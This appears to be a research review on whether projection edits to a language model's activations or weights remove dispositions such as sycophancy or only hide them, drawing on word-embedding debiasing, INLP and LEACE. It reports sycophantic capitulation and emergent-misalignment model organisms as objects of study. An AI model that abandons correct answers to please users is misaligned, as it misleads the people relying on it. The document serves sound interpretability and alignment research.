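# Do projection edits remove a value disposition from a language model or only hide it?

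## What is a projection edit, and what would count as removing a value disposition?

A projection edit changes a language model by deleting one or a few directions from the vectors (long lists of numbers) the model computes with. Researchers make these edits because some tendencies, such as flattering the user or giving malicious advice, seem to line up with particular directions, so deleting the direction might delete the tendency. Before today's chatbots, researchers used the same operation to remove gender bias from word embeddings, which are tables that give every word one fixed vector. In 2019, other researchers showed that they could still recover most of the bias.

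Experiments are needed to find out whether the same thing happens to values in a language model, but the answer also depends on what "removed" means. People use that word for results of very different strength.

### Vectors, directions and how to find them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as connected by a residual stream, which holds a vector at each position. Every block reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. After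 the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream's vector into a score for each possible next token.

What a block adds to the stream stays there until a later block cancels it. The individual numbers in the vector have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and the model's matrices together would not change the model's behaviour. So researchers look for directions. A direction is one axis in this space, written as a vector $v$ of length 1, and the product $v^\top h$ measures how far an internal vector $h$ extends along it. A subspace is the span of several directions.

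The usual way to find a direction for a trait is the difference of means, which is the average vector for examples with the trait minus the average for examples without it. This section uses sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, as its example. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied one form of it, in which the model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong answer. Their direction is the average vector for exchanges in which the model gave in minus the average for exchanges in which it kept its answer. They take the difference within each question before averaging over questions, because otherwise the direction might separate hard questions from easy ones instead.

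A sycophancy direction is estimated from a particular set of examples, and another set would give a somewhat different direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three difference-of-means vectors for sycophancy. The most effective one came from replies with a short phrase of agreement or disagreement added, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake."

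Once researchers have a direction for a behaviour, they can steer the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its internal vectors to strengthen or weaken the behaviour. They can also train a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from those vectors.

### The edit itself

To project out a single direction, one measures how much of it a vector contains and subtracts exactly that much: $h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$. For a subspace, let the columns of a matrix $V$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. The general form is then

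$$h' = (I - \alpha VV^\top)\,h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, spell out the cases. A value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the component, $\alpha = 1$ deletes it, and anything above 1 flips its sign. "Projection edit" without further comment means $\alpha = 1$.

For example, in two dimensions, let $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $v^\top h = 2$, and subtracting $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ leaves $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose product with $v$ is zero. Both coordinates changed, but the edit removed only the component along $v$ and left everything perpendicular to $v$ intact. In a real model, the vector has thousands of dimensions, and the edit typically removes between one and a dozen of them.

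Unlike steering, which adds the same amount to every vector, a projection removes each vector's component along $v$. The size of the change therefore depends on the vector, and a vector with no component along $v$ does not change.

### Where one can apply it

The simplest place to apply a projection edit is a table of word vectors. Editing each row once is enough, because no further computation runs on the table until somebody uses it.

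An edit at one layer may not last, because later layers can write the deleted component back into the residual stream. For this reason *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projects its direction out at all 80 layers of the model it studies, and Aamir and Bin Adil project theirs out at three points in every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* also ran the same edit with a random direction as a control. The control changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study remained. Without such a control, one cannot tell whether an effect comes from deleting the chosen direction or from disturbing the model at all.

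The third option is to edit the weights. If a matrix $W$ writes to the stream, one replaces it with

$$W' = (I - vv^\top)\,W$$

and from then on that matrix cannot write anything along $v$. There is a practical reason to prefer this. As Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, point out, interventions on running activations depart from the computation that optimised serving systems expect, whereas a weight edit yields an ordinary standalone model.

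The two versions can be exactly equivalent. Write $P$ for $I - vv^\top$. The stream is a sum, and projecting a sum is the same as projecting each term:

$$P(e + w_1 + \dots + w_n) = Pe + Pw_1 + \dots + Pw_n$$

Here $e$ is the embedding and each $w$ is the vector one block adds to the stream. Each $w$ has the form $Wz + b$, so projecting $W$ and $b$ once, in advance, gives the same stream at every layer as projecting the running vector at every step.

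This only works if the weight edit covers every component that writes to the residual stream. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the documentation of a software library for inspecting models, broadly shows which weights these are: the token embeddings, the position embeddings if the model has them, every attention output matrix, every MLP output matrix, and the biases. The library makes one edit of this kind by default. It deletes the direction in which all coordinates are equal from these weights, and the model's predictions do not change because the normalisation step before each block discards that component anyway.

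*The Pain Axis* (2026) describes a complete weight edit, which covers the embeddings and both kinds of output matrix and sets the component to zero at every layer. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) edited only six matrices in three layers of a 48-layer model. Nadaf notes that the edit is exact for those matrices but does not affect any other route into the same coordinate. This partial edit is much weaker than projection at every layer, even though it uses the same formula. Some models, including Gemma 3, rescale each coordinate of a block's output before adding it to the stream, which can reintroduce a component along $v$ after projection.

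The last place to apply the projection is the final vector $h$, just before the unembedding, where HeadEdit operates. If $W_U$ is the unembedding, the new scores are $W_U(I - \alpha VV^\top)h$. The algebra is the same whether we treat this as an edit to the vector or to the matrix. The projection now acts on the matrix's input side, and every layer below processes a given text exactly as before. The scores change by $-\alpha (W_U V)(V^\top h)$, which depends on $h$, so the correction varies with the prompt. To find $V$, He and colleagues collect the differences between good and bad completions, subtract the average difference, and keep the few axes along which the rest varies most, rather than using a plain difference of means.

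### What a value disposition is

A value disposition is a model's stable tendency to favour, endorse or act on something across many prompts and contexts. Sycophancy counts here because a sycophantic model regularly favours agreement over accuracy, although one can dispute whether this is a value in any deep sense.

A single answer doesn't establish a disposition, because a model that gives in once may have been unsure or may have reacted to a particular phrase in the objection. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore used 568 trivia questions, four kinds of objection (plain doubt, appeal to an authority, distress, and appeal to what others think) and five wordings of each kind. Their earlier work had used only one sentence per kind, and one of its findings, a contrast between kinds of objection in a small Llama model, did not hold up when they varied the wording.

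A stated opinion is not a disposition either. A model can rate honesty above pleasing people when asked and still, two turns later, replace a correct answer with one the user prefers. An edit could change either the stated opinion or the behavior without changing the other.

A disposition is harder to separate from knowledge. Often, a model that gives in to a user still has the right answer. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work arguing that the correct answer is present internally and something else overrides it. The model can also recognise sycophancy, and it should keep that ability because it needs to recognise a flatterer to edit fiction well. Nadaf draws this distinction for misalignment, separating a standing disposition to be a bad assistant from the capability to depict a bad character on request. An edit that removes the capability along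 with the disposition removes more than intended.

Sycophancy also resembles a useful disposition, the willingness to accept a correction. In the smallest model Aamir and Bin Adil tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, objections turned five correct answers wrong for every wrong answer they corrected. At 14 billion parameters the ratio was 0.7, so objections did more good than harm. A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a sycophancy test, but it would be worse to work with.

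### Four things "removed" can mean

In order of increasing strength, someone who says that an edit removed sycophancy may be claiming that:

1. The chosen measure reads zero. On the test questions, the model no longer gives up correct answers when the user objects.
2. Nobody can read the trait from the internal vectors any more. A freshly trained probe cannot tell whether the model is inclined to give in.
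3. The model no longer uses it. Nothing left inside pushes its answers towards agreement.
4. It does not come back, whether under new kinds of pressure or after modest further training.

An edit has *hidden*, or suppressed, a disposition if the first claim holds but a later one fails. It has removed the disposition in the full sense only if all four claims hold.

The first claim can be nearly trivial. If the measure is the component along $v$, a complete projection sets it to zero however the model behaves. A behavioural measure is better, but the model has to show the behaviour before the edit. *The Pain Axis* reports that deleting a "pain direction" left behaviour essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models, but it also reports that the models had shown no distress on the neutral prompts beforehand, so there was little for the edit to remove. Models do show sycophancy before the edit, and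 in Qwen2.5-7B, projecting out the sycophancy direction cut the rate of lost answers by 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the total. That effect is real but too small to meet even the first claim.

The second and third claims are separate because a probe can detect information that the model does not use. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that linear probes detect sycophancy in the residual stream of a Gemma-3 model with 99.6% accuracy, but this does not show that the model acts on what the probes detect. Aamir and Bin Adil scored each direction by how often it ranked an exchange in which the model gave in above one in which it held firm. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Llama-3.1-8B direction scored 0.71, just over the threshold of 0.70 they had set in advance, and deleting it had no detectable effect. The Qwen2.5-7B direction scored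 0.78, and deleting it did have an effect.

Conversely, the second claim, as people usually test it, does not imply the third. Certain projections can guarantee linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier predicts a property better than a constant guess, but a model's layers are not linear and may pick up what such a classifier misses. The fourth claim is why a disposition counts as hidden rather than removed when a probe can still read it but the model does not use it. Further training could make the model use that signal again.

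The fourth claim matters most to anyone who relies on the edited model, but a fixed set of test questions cannot establish it. A model might keep its answer under every objection in the test set, yet change it when the same user claims to be a doctor, or after a company fine-tunes it on friendly customer-service chats.

### The same line in unlearning research

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular data, has run into the same problem. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts methods by intention. Removal-intended methods aim to eliminate the knowledge, while suppression-intended methods control only the output, so the model may still encode the knowledge. The survey reviews evidence that removal-intended methods often achieve only suppression. In one case, a model that no longer answered a full question gave the correct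 answer when researchers prompted it with only part of that question. In others, further fine-tuning brought the forgotten material back even though the new training data did not contain it.

The survey counts an edit as removal only if it changes the model's parameters, and it classes edits to internal vectors as suppression. This distinction seems too simple for projections, because a run-time projection at every layer computes the same function as a complete weight edit. The place of the edit therefore cannot by itself determine whether it is removal. The run-time version is easier to reverse, however, because the original weights are still there and switching the edit off restores the old model.

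The ideal result of unlearning is the model one would get by retraining without the data in question. Work on values mostly lacks such a model for comparison, because nobody can list the documents that made a chatbot sycophantic. Researchers partly get around this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad tendency. Nadaf's are copies of an ordinary Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and the original model shows what successful removal should look like.

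## What did hard debiasing of word embeddings remove, and what did it leave?

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) introduced hard debiasing, a projection edit meant to remove gender stereotypes from word embeddings. They used a public embedding trained on Google News, which gives each word a vector of 300 numbers, and scaled every vector to length 1. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the product $w^\top v$ measures how similar two words with vectors $w$ and $v$ are. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is roughly the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen", so a program can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. The same arithmetic completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

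### The method

Hard debiasing starts by finding the gender direction. A single pair of words gives a poor estimate because words have other uses. For example, "man" is also an exclamation and a verb. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man and Mary/John, and found the axis along which the words in each pair differ most consistently. This axis, $g$, explained most of the variation in the ten differences.

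The second step, neutralizing, deletes the component along $g$ from the vector of every word that should have no gender. "Father" and "queen" are gendered by definition, so they keep theirs. The researchers picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 words out of three million. They treated all other words as neutral and rescaled each neutral vector to length 1 after the projection.

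The third step, equalizing, makes the two words in a gendered pair differ only along $g$. In the original embedding, "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ in other directions, and "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother". Equalizing replaces the parts of the two vectors perpendicular to $g$ with their average, then gives the two words equal and opposite components along $g$. Since "babysit" has no component along $g$ after neutralizing, it is then equally close to both words. The drawback is that "grandfather" also has a legal sense (to grandfather a regulation) that "grandmother" lacks, and equalizing erases that difference.

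The method worked very well by the measures of the time. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality moved by less than half a point. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she/he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. For the female counterpart of "doctor", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the edited one returned "physician".

### Direct and indirect bias

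Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias. The first, direct bias, is a gender-neutral word's association with gendered words. They measured it as the average size of the words' components along $g$, which was 0.08 for 327 occupations. Neutralizing the words sets it to zero.

Indirect bias is an association between two neutral words that comes from gender. Their example is that "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. Deleting "she", "he" and every other gendered word from the vocabulary would not change this. To estimate how much of a similarity is due to gender, they computed how much of it disappears when one projects out $g$:

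$$\beta(w,v) = \frac{1}{w^\top v}\left(w^\top v - \frac{w_\perp^\top v_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert\,\lVert v_\perp\rVert}\right)$$

Here $w_\perp$ is $w$ without its component along $g$. $\beta$ is 67% for "receptionist" and "softball" but −1% for "pitcher" and "softball", as expected for two words related by sport.

Before the edit, "receptionist" and "waitress" were among the five occupations furthest towards softball on the softball–football axis. Afterwards, "infielder" and "major leaguer" had entered the top five, although "bookkeeper" was still there. The researchers called this promising, but they had no ground truth for indirect bias and did not measure how much of it remained across the vocabulary.

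### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, did measure it. They tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a method from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). GN-GloVe changes how word vectors are trained instead of editing them afterwards. It adds two terms to the training objective of GloVe, a standard algorithm that fits word vectors to counts of which words occur together. One term pushes male and female seed words apart in the last coordinate of the vector. The other penalises neutral words for any component along the gender direction in the remaining coordinates. Anyone who wants gender-neutral vectors can then drop the last coordinate.

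For each method, Gonen and Goldberg excluded the words that are gendered by definition. They defined every other word's original bias as its component along "he" minus "she" in the corresponding unedited embedding, then looked for traces of that bias in the debiased vectors.

In the clustering test, an algorithm split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups, using only the distances between their vectors. The score was how well the two groups matched gender. In the classification test, a kernel classifier (one that can draw curved boundaries) trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words, then predicted the gender of the other 4,000. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

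After debiasing, "nurse" no longer leans towards "she" but still sits near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". To measure this remaining bias, "Lipstick on a Pig" computed the share of male-biased or female-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated it with the word's original bias. It ran a similar test on professions alone, counting each profession's male-biased neighbours.

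| Test | Google News embedding | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbours' bias against original bias (correlation) | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Hard debiasing removed some of the signal but left most of it. The classifier's error rate rose from about 2% to 11%, and the correlation for professions fell noticeably. Compared with hard debiasing, GN-GloVe looks better on clustering and much worse on classification.

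The last test repeats three earlier association experiments, which check whether female names lie closer to one set of words and male names to another. Gonen and Goldberg used names because both methods handle words like "girl" and "brother" well. After hard debiasing, the associations with family versus career ($p$ reported as 0), arts versus mathematics ($p = 0.00016$) and arts versus science ($p = 0.047$) were still significant. For GN-GloVe, the $p$-values were 0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.006. This is the weakest of the four tests, because a $p$-value is evidence that an association exists but doesn't measure how much it shrank.

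### Why so much was left

The arithmetic of similarity explains most of this. One can split the similarity of two words into a part along $g$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$w^\top v = (g^\top w)(g^\top v) + w_\perp^\top v_\perp$$

Suppose two occupation words have a similarity of 0.5 and each has a component of 0.08 along $g$, the average that Bolukbasi and colleagues measured. Gender then contributes 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of the similarity, and projection and rescaling lower the total to 0.497. Even if both components were 0.3, it would fall only to 0.45. So the edit hardly changes the similarities between neutral words, and words that were close together because of gender stay close. "Receptionist" and "softball" can lose 67% of their similarity only if that similarity was small to begin with.

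The original evaluation was unlikely to catch this, because it mostly measured the quantity that the edit sets to zero. This is obvious for direct bias and largely true of the analogies. The program scored a pair of words by how closely their difference lined up with "she" minus "he". After equalizing, the difference between "she" and "he" lies entirely along $g$, while the difference between two neutral words has no component along $g$. A pair of neutral words therefore scores zero whatever else the embedding contains, so "nurse" and "surgeon" could not have reappeared as a she/he analogy.

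Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a good indicator of a word's gender association but does not determine it. Other directions carry the same information, so later methods repeat the projection many times or compute a single edit that prevents any linear classifier from recovering it.

### How much of what is left is bias?

The 2016 paper did name indirect bias. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge this in a footnote, but add that the paper did not measure the problem before and after the edit and offered no method for it. Their criticism seems fair. The 2016 abstract also promised embeddings that applications could use "without amplifying gender bias", which was more than the evidence supported.

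Some of the remaining similarity should be there. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons other than gender. They also say they wanted to preserve associations within stereotyped topics such as fashion and football. Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test includes "bra", "sew" and "diets" among the female-biased words and "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp" among the male-biased ones. Any useful embedding will place the sports words near each other, and a clustering algorithm that groups them will score well above 50% at "recovering gender". So a debiased embedding shouldn't be expected to score 50%, and nobody knows what it should score. The test also covers only the 1,000 most biased words out of about 26,000.

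Still, this reply doesn't help someone who wants to build a fair system on the embedding. In Gonen and Goldberg's example, a program that sorts CVs learns to favour men from past hiring decisions. It can do this through stereotyped words even if the CVs never contain "he" or "she", and the effect on the applicant is the same whether those words are close together because of topic or because of gender.

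### Does it reach applications?

The first results conflict on whether such programs pick up the remaining bias. Zhao and colleagues tested coreference resolution, the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to, on sentences that pair occupations with pronouns that either fit the stereotype or go against it. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system scored 30.2 points higher on the stereotyped sentences. Hard debiasing roughly halved this gap, to 15.7 points, with almost no loss of general accuracy. GN-GloVe cut it to 20.5 points, or 16.1 without the gender coordinate.

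Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found the opposite on another task. They trained networks to predict people's occupations from short biographies and measured how much the rate of correct answers differed between men and women, averaged over 28 occupations. The gap was 0.091 with ordinary vectors and 0.119 with hard-debiased ones. They attribute the increase to the neutral words that make up about 95% of a biography. Hard debiasing removed the small, noisy gender components of these words, which had been obscuring the clear signal from words like "he" and "she". A classifier that read gender from the network's internal vectors also improved slightly, from 86% to 88%.

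They then applied the method to every word, including "he" and "she", so that the two words in each pair had the same vector. This lowered the gap to 0.069 and the gender classifier to 66%. When they tested the steps separately, merging the pairs without projecting gave a gap of 0.080, while projecting every word without merging the pairs gave 0.103, worse than no edit. They suggest that projection leaves too much gender in the explicitly gendered words. "He" and "she" still differ in other directions, and a network can learn to use those.

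The two results are probably compatible. The coreference test depends on how close a pronoun is to an occupation, which hard debiasing equalizes, but a biography classifier can use any cue to gender.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether an embedding's score on a standard association test tracks the bias of systems trained on it. They made embeddings more or less biased, trained coreference and hate-speech detection systems on them, and found no reliable correlation across hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They deliberately left out projection methods because these do not change a word's neighbours and so, they expected, would improve the association score without changing the application's bias. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about hard debiasing, and the halved coreference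 gap goes against that expectation for at least one task.

The correlation was missing partly because the measures were mismatched. The association test compared, for instance, mathematics with the arts, while the coreference test was about occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) took the association test's word lists from the application's own test data. The correlation with coreference bias rose from around zero to between 0.83 and 0.91, but the correlation for hate-speech detection stayed weak. Even where the correlation was strong, an embedding with an association score of zero still produced a coreference gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

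According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), research on language models has the same problem of mismatched measures. The results of this research are also mixed. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to give "women" and "men" equal probability in answer to questions such as who has difficulty repaying a loan. They then trained the models to predict facts about people, such as whether someone earns over $50,000. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, though often only slightly. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) compared eight models without editing them. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite Chilean surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than it gave common surnames, yet it scored otherwise identical applicants practically the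 same. Across the eight models, the correlation between status association and biased decisions was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could be very different.

### What carries over to language models

Two problems with measuring bias in debiased word embeddings also apply to edited language models. After an edit deletes a sycophancy direction, a zero component along that direction is no evidence about the model's behaviour. A classifier that still detects "sycophancy" after the edit may be detecting politeness or sincere praise, since the model's vectors for these will legitimately resemble its vectors for flattery.

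The result from Prost and colleagues is a more specific reason for caution, because projection edits on language models most resemble the version of hard debiasing that did not help. That version projected every word without merging the pairs. Projection edits on language models also usually have no equalizing step, and they apply to every token because there is no list of neutral words.

However, a system trained on an edited static word embedding can learn to use whatever the edit left, whereas the later layers of a language model were trained before the edit. Those layers may rely on the deleted direction and be unable to use the other traces, in which case the edit would change behaviour much more than the embedding results suggest. On the other hand, they continue computing after the edit and can use the traces to write the deleted component back.

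*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides some evidence that edits can do more in a language model than in word embeddings. Karvonen and Marks gave models CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, together with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, despite prompts warning against bias. They then edited the race and gender directions at each layer by moving the component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, since setting it to zero left some models unable to give valid answers. The differences fell below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. The directions came from a simple synthetic dataset, yet the edit also worked when the only clue to race was the applicant's college. This is a much better result than hard debiasing achieved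 in applications, but it covers only behaviour with the model's weights unchanged and doesn't show what a newly trained layer could recover.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) showed in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* that retraining can undo a behavioural improvement. They debiased RoBERTa, an earlier language model, through its training data instead of by projection, again for predicting occupations from biographies. They measured bias as the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the model's accuracy gap between women and men. Training on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation cut this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32. When they then froze the model's internal layers and retrained only the final classification layer on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation rose back to 0.70. The balanced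 data had mainly changed how the final layer used gender, and gender was still almost as easy to extract from the internal layers' vectors.

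## What can a projection guarantee about the information left behind?

A kernel classifier could still recover gender from hard-debiased word vectors, so researchers looked for edits with a guarantee. An edit can provably stop linear classifiers from learning a property, often by deleting a single direction. This guarantee has strict limits, and two small examples show most of them.

### Deleting directions until no classifier works

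In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear classifier to predict a property from a model's vectors, then delete the direction the classifier uses. They repeat both steps on the edited vectors until no new classifier beats guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated the two genders perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance, but a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The researchers expected this, since INLP is designed only to stop linear classifiers.

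Their other conclusion, that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions, seems to have been mostly a product of the method. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) deleted only the difference between the class means. They needed one projection where INLP needed 10 to 15, and the neural network's accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.6%. INLP improved some association-test scores more, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement by adding random projections to their own method. Part of INLP's apparent success therefore came from deleting many directions, regardless of which ones.

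INLP needs so many rounds because its classifier is a support vector machine, whose boundary depends mostly on the vectors closest to the other class and little on those deep inside each class. The direction it finds therefore usually differs slightly from the difference between the class means, and deleting that direction leaves part of the difference for the next classifier to find.

### Why the means matter

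In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that a property is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector. If $X$ is the internal vector and $Z$ is the class label, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

In the theorem, a linear classifier does "better" than a constant guess if its average loss is lower. A linear predictor outputs $b + WX$, and a loss function $L$ measures how wrong that output is. The theorem covers every loss that is convex in the prediction, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. Half of the proof follows directly from Jensen's inequality, which says that for a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of their average.

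Take any linear predictor and consider the vectors in one class. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss on that class is at least the loss of the average prediction, which is $b + W$ times the class mean. If all classes share the same mean $\mu$, this average prediction is the same for all of them, so

$$\mathbb{E}[L(b + WX,\, Z)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[L(b + W\mu,\, Z)].$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that ignores its input, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant one. Conversely, if the means differ, a linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy than the best constant one by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

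A matrix $P$ therefore guards a property exactly when it sends every difference between class means to zero. Because $k$ classes have at most $k-1$ independent differences, removing one direction is enough for a trait that is either present or absent. That direction is the difference of means, which most researchers who edit language models already use. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, their method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than the baseline.

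### A direction from the wrong examples

The theorem requires the difference of means to be computed from the vectors being edited. Suppose researchers estimate a sycophancy direction from trivia questions, where the average vectors for giving in and holding firm differ only along the first of two axes, so the direction is $(1,0)$. They then apply the edit to requests for feedback on essays, where the vectors average $(2,1)$ when the trait is present and $(-2,-1)$ when it is absent.

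Deleting $(1,0)$ moves these averages to $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, leaving a gap of 2 on the second axis. If the vectors scatter around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a classifier that uses only the sign of the second coordinate is still right about 98% of the time.

The true difference of means on the essay requests is $(4,2)$, or about $(0.89, 0.45)$ when scaled to length 1. Deleting that direction moves both averages to $(0,0)$. Because the averages are then equal, the trait is linearly guarded.

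The gap that survives the projection equals the original gap times the sine of the angle between the two directions. Here the angle is 27 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.89), so 45% of the gap remains. Removing a nearly correct direction can therefore leave a trait easy to read, especially if the original gap was large compared with the scatter.

### The smallest edit that works

Many matrices meet the condition. An ordinary projection along the true difference of means is one of them. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that meets it while changing the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. It has three steps:

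1. Subtract the overall mean and *whiten* the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Project out the differences between class means as they appear in the whitened space.
3. Undo the whitening and add the overall mean back.

For two classes with difference of means $\delta$, overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, these steps combine into

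$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

Like an ordinary projection, LEACE moves each vector only along $\delta$, but it moves the vectors less on average because it accounts for how the coordinates vary together. An ordinary projection removes a vector's whole component along $\delta$, including any part unrelated to the trait. LEACE may leave a component along $\delta$, but the average component is the same for both classes, so linear guardedness does not require a zero component.

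### Partial and overshooting edits destroy nothing

The guarantee also requires a full projection along $v$, with strength $\alpha = 1$. At any other strength, one can recover the original vector $h$ from the edited vector $h'$:

$$h = h' + \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,(v^\top h')\,v$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, a component of 4 shrinks to 0.4, and multiplying by 10 restores it. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it becomes $-2$, and multiplying by $-2$ restores it. Any linear classifier that worked before the edit works just as well afterwards once its weights are rescaled. Ravfogel and colleagues note more generally that a full-rank linear transformation is invertible and so cannot guard anything.

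In practice a probe might still miss the shrunken component. People often train probes with a penalty on large weights, and reading a component at a hundredth of its original size requires large weights. The probe could then score near chance even though the edit erased nothing.

Partial and overshooting edits can still change behaviour a lot, because the later layers were trained on the component at its original size and sign. An overshooting edit might score better on a sycophancy test than a full projection, by pushing the model towards disagreement. But it can't count as removal, since all the information about the trait is still in the vector.

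### Equal means with different distributions

Suppose an edit has made the means equal. On one axis, half of the trait-present vectors sit at $+3$ and half at $-3$, while all the trait-absent vectors sit at 0. This could happen if a model gives in for two different reasons, such as deferring to an expert and comforting an upset user, and these shift the vectors in opposite directions.

Both classes have a mean of 0, so the trait is linearly guarded. A logistic regression trained on equal numbers of each class learns a weight of zero and gives every vector a probability of 50%. LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged because there is no difference in means to remove. But checking whether the absolute value exceeds 1.5 separates the classes perfectly.

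Even a linear classifier does better than chance here. Labeling everything above 1.5 as trait-present gets the vectors at $+3$ and 0 right and only those at $-3$ wrong, for an accuracy of 75%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) define guardedness separately for accuracy for a similar reason. A classifier can be right every time with only slightly more than 50% confidence, and its cross-entropy is then barely better than that of a constant guess.

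A language model could easily compute the absolute value. Many neural networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Adding the ReLU of $x$ to the ReLU of $-x$ gives $|x|$. The trait-present vectors then have the value 3 and the trait-absent ones 0, so the means differ again and a linear probe can tell the two groups apart. Linear guardedness at one layer therefore does not guarantee linear guardedness at the next.

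### One dataset, one layer

Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE one layer at a time because each edit changes what the later layers receive. They edit the first layer's vectors, run them through the next layer, and fit the next edit to the output. Fitting all the edits to the original model and applying them together could leave some of the information in place. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier edit deleted, a problem covered in its own section below.

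They used this procedure to erase parts of speech from every layer of several language models. For LLaMA 7B, the error in predicting ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on the deleted information. An older linear method, SAL, raised the error to 3.24, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the additional increase to damage to other useful features. The random control did not reveal this extra damage, so a harmless random deletion does not show that an edit was precise. Parts of speech are also a very broad property, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower ones.

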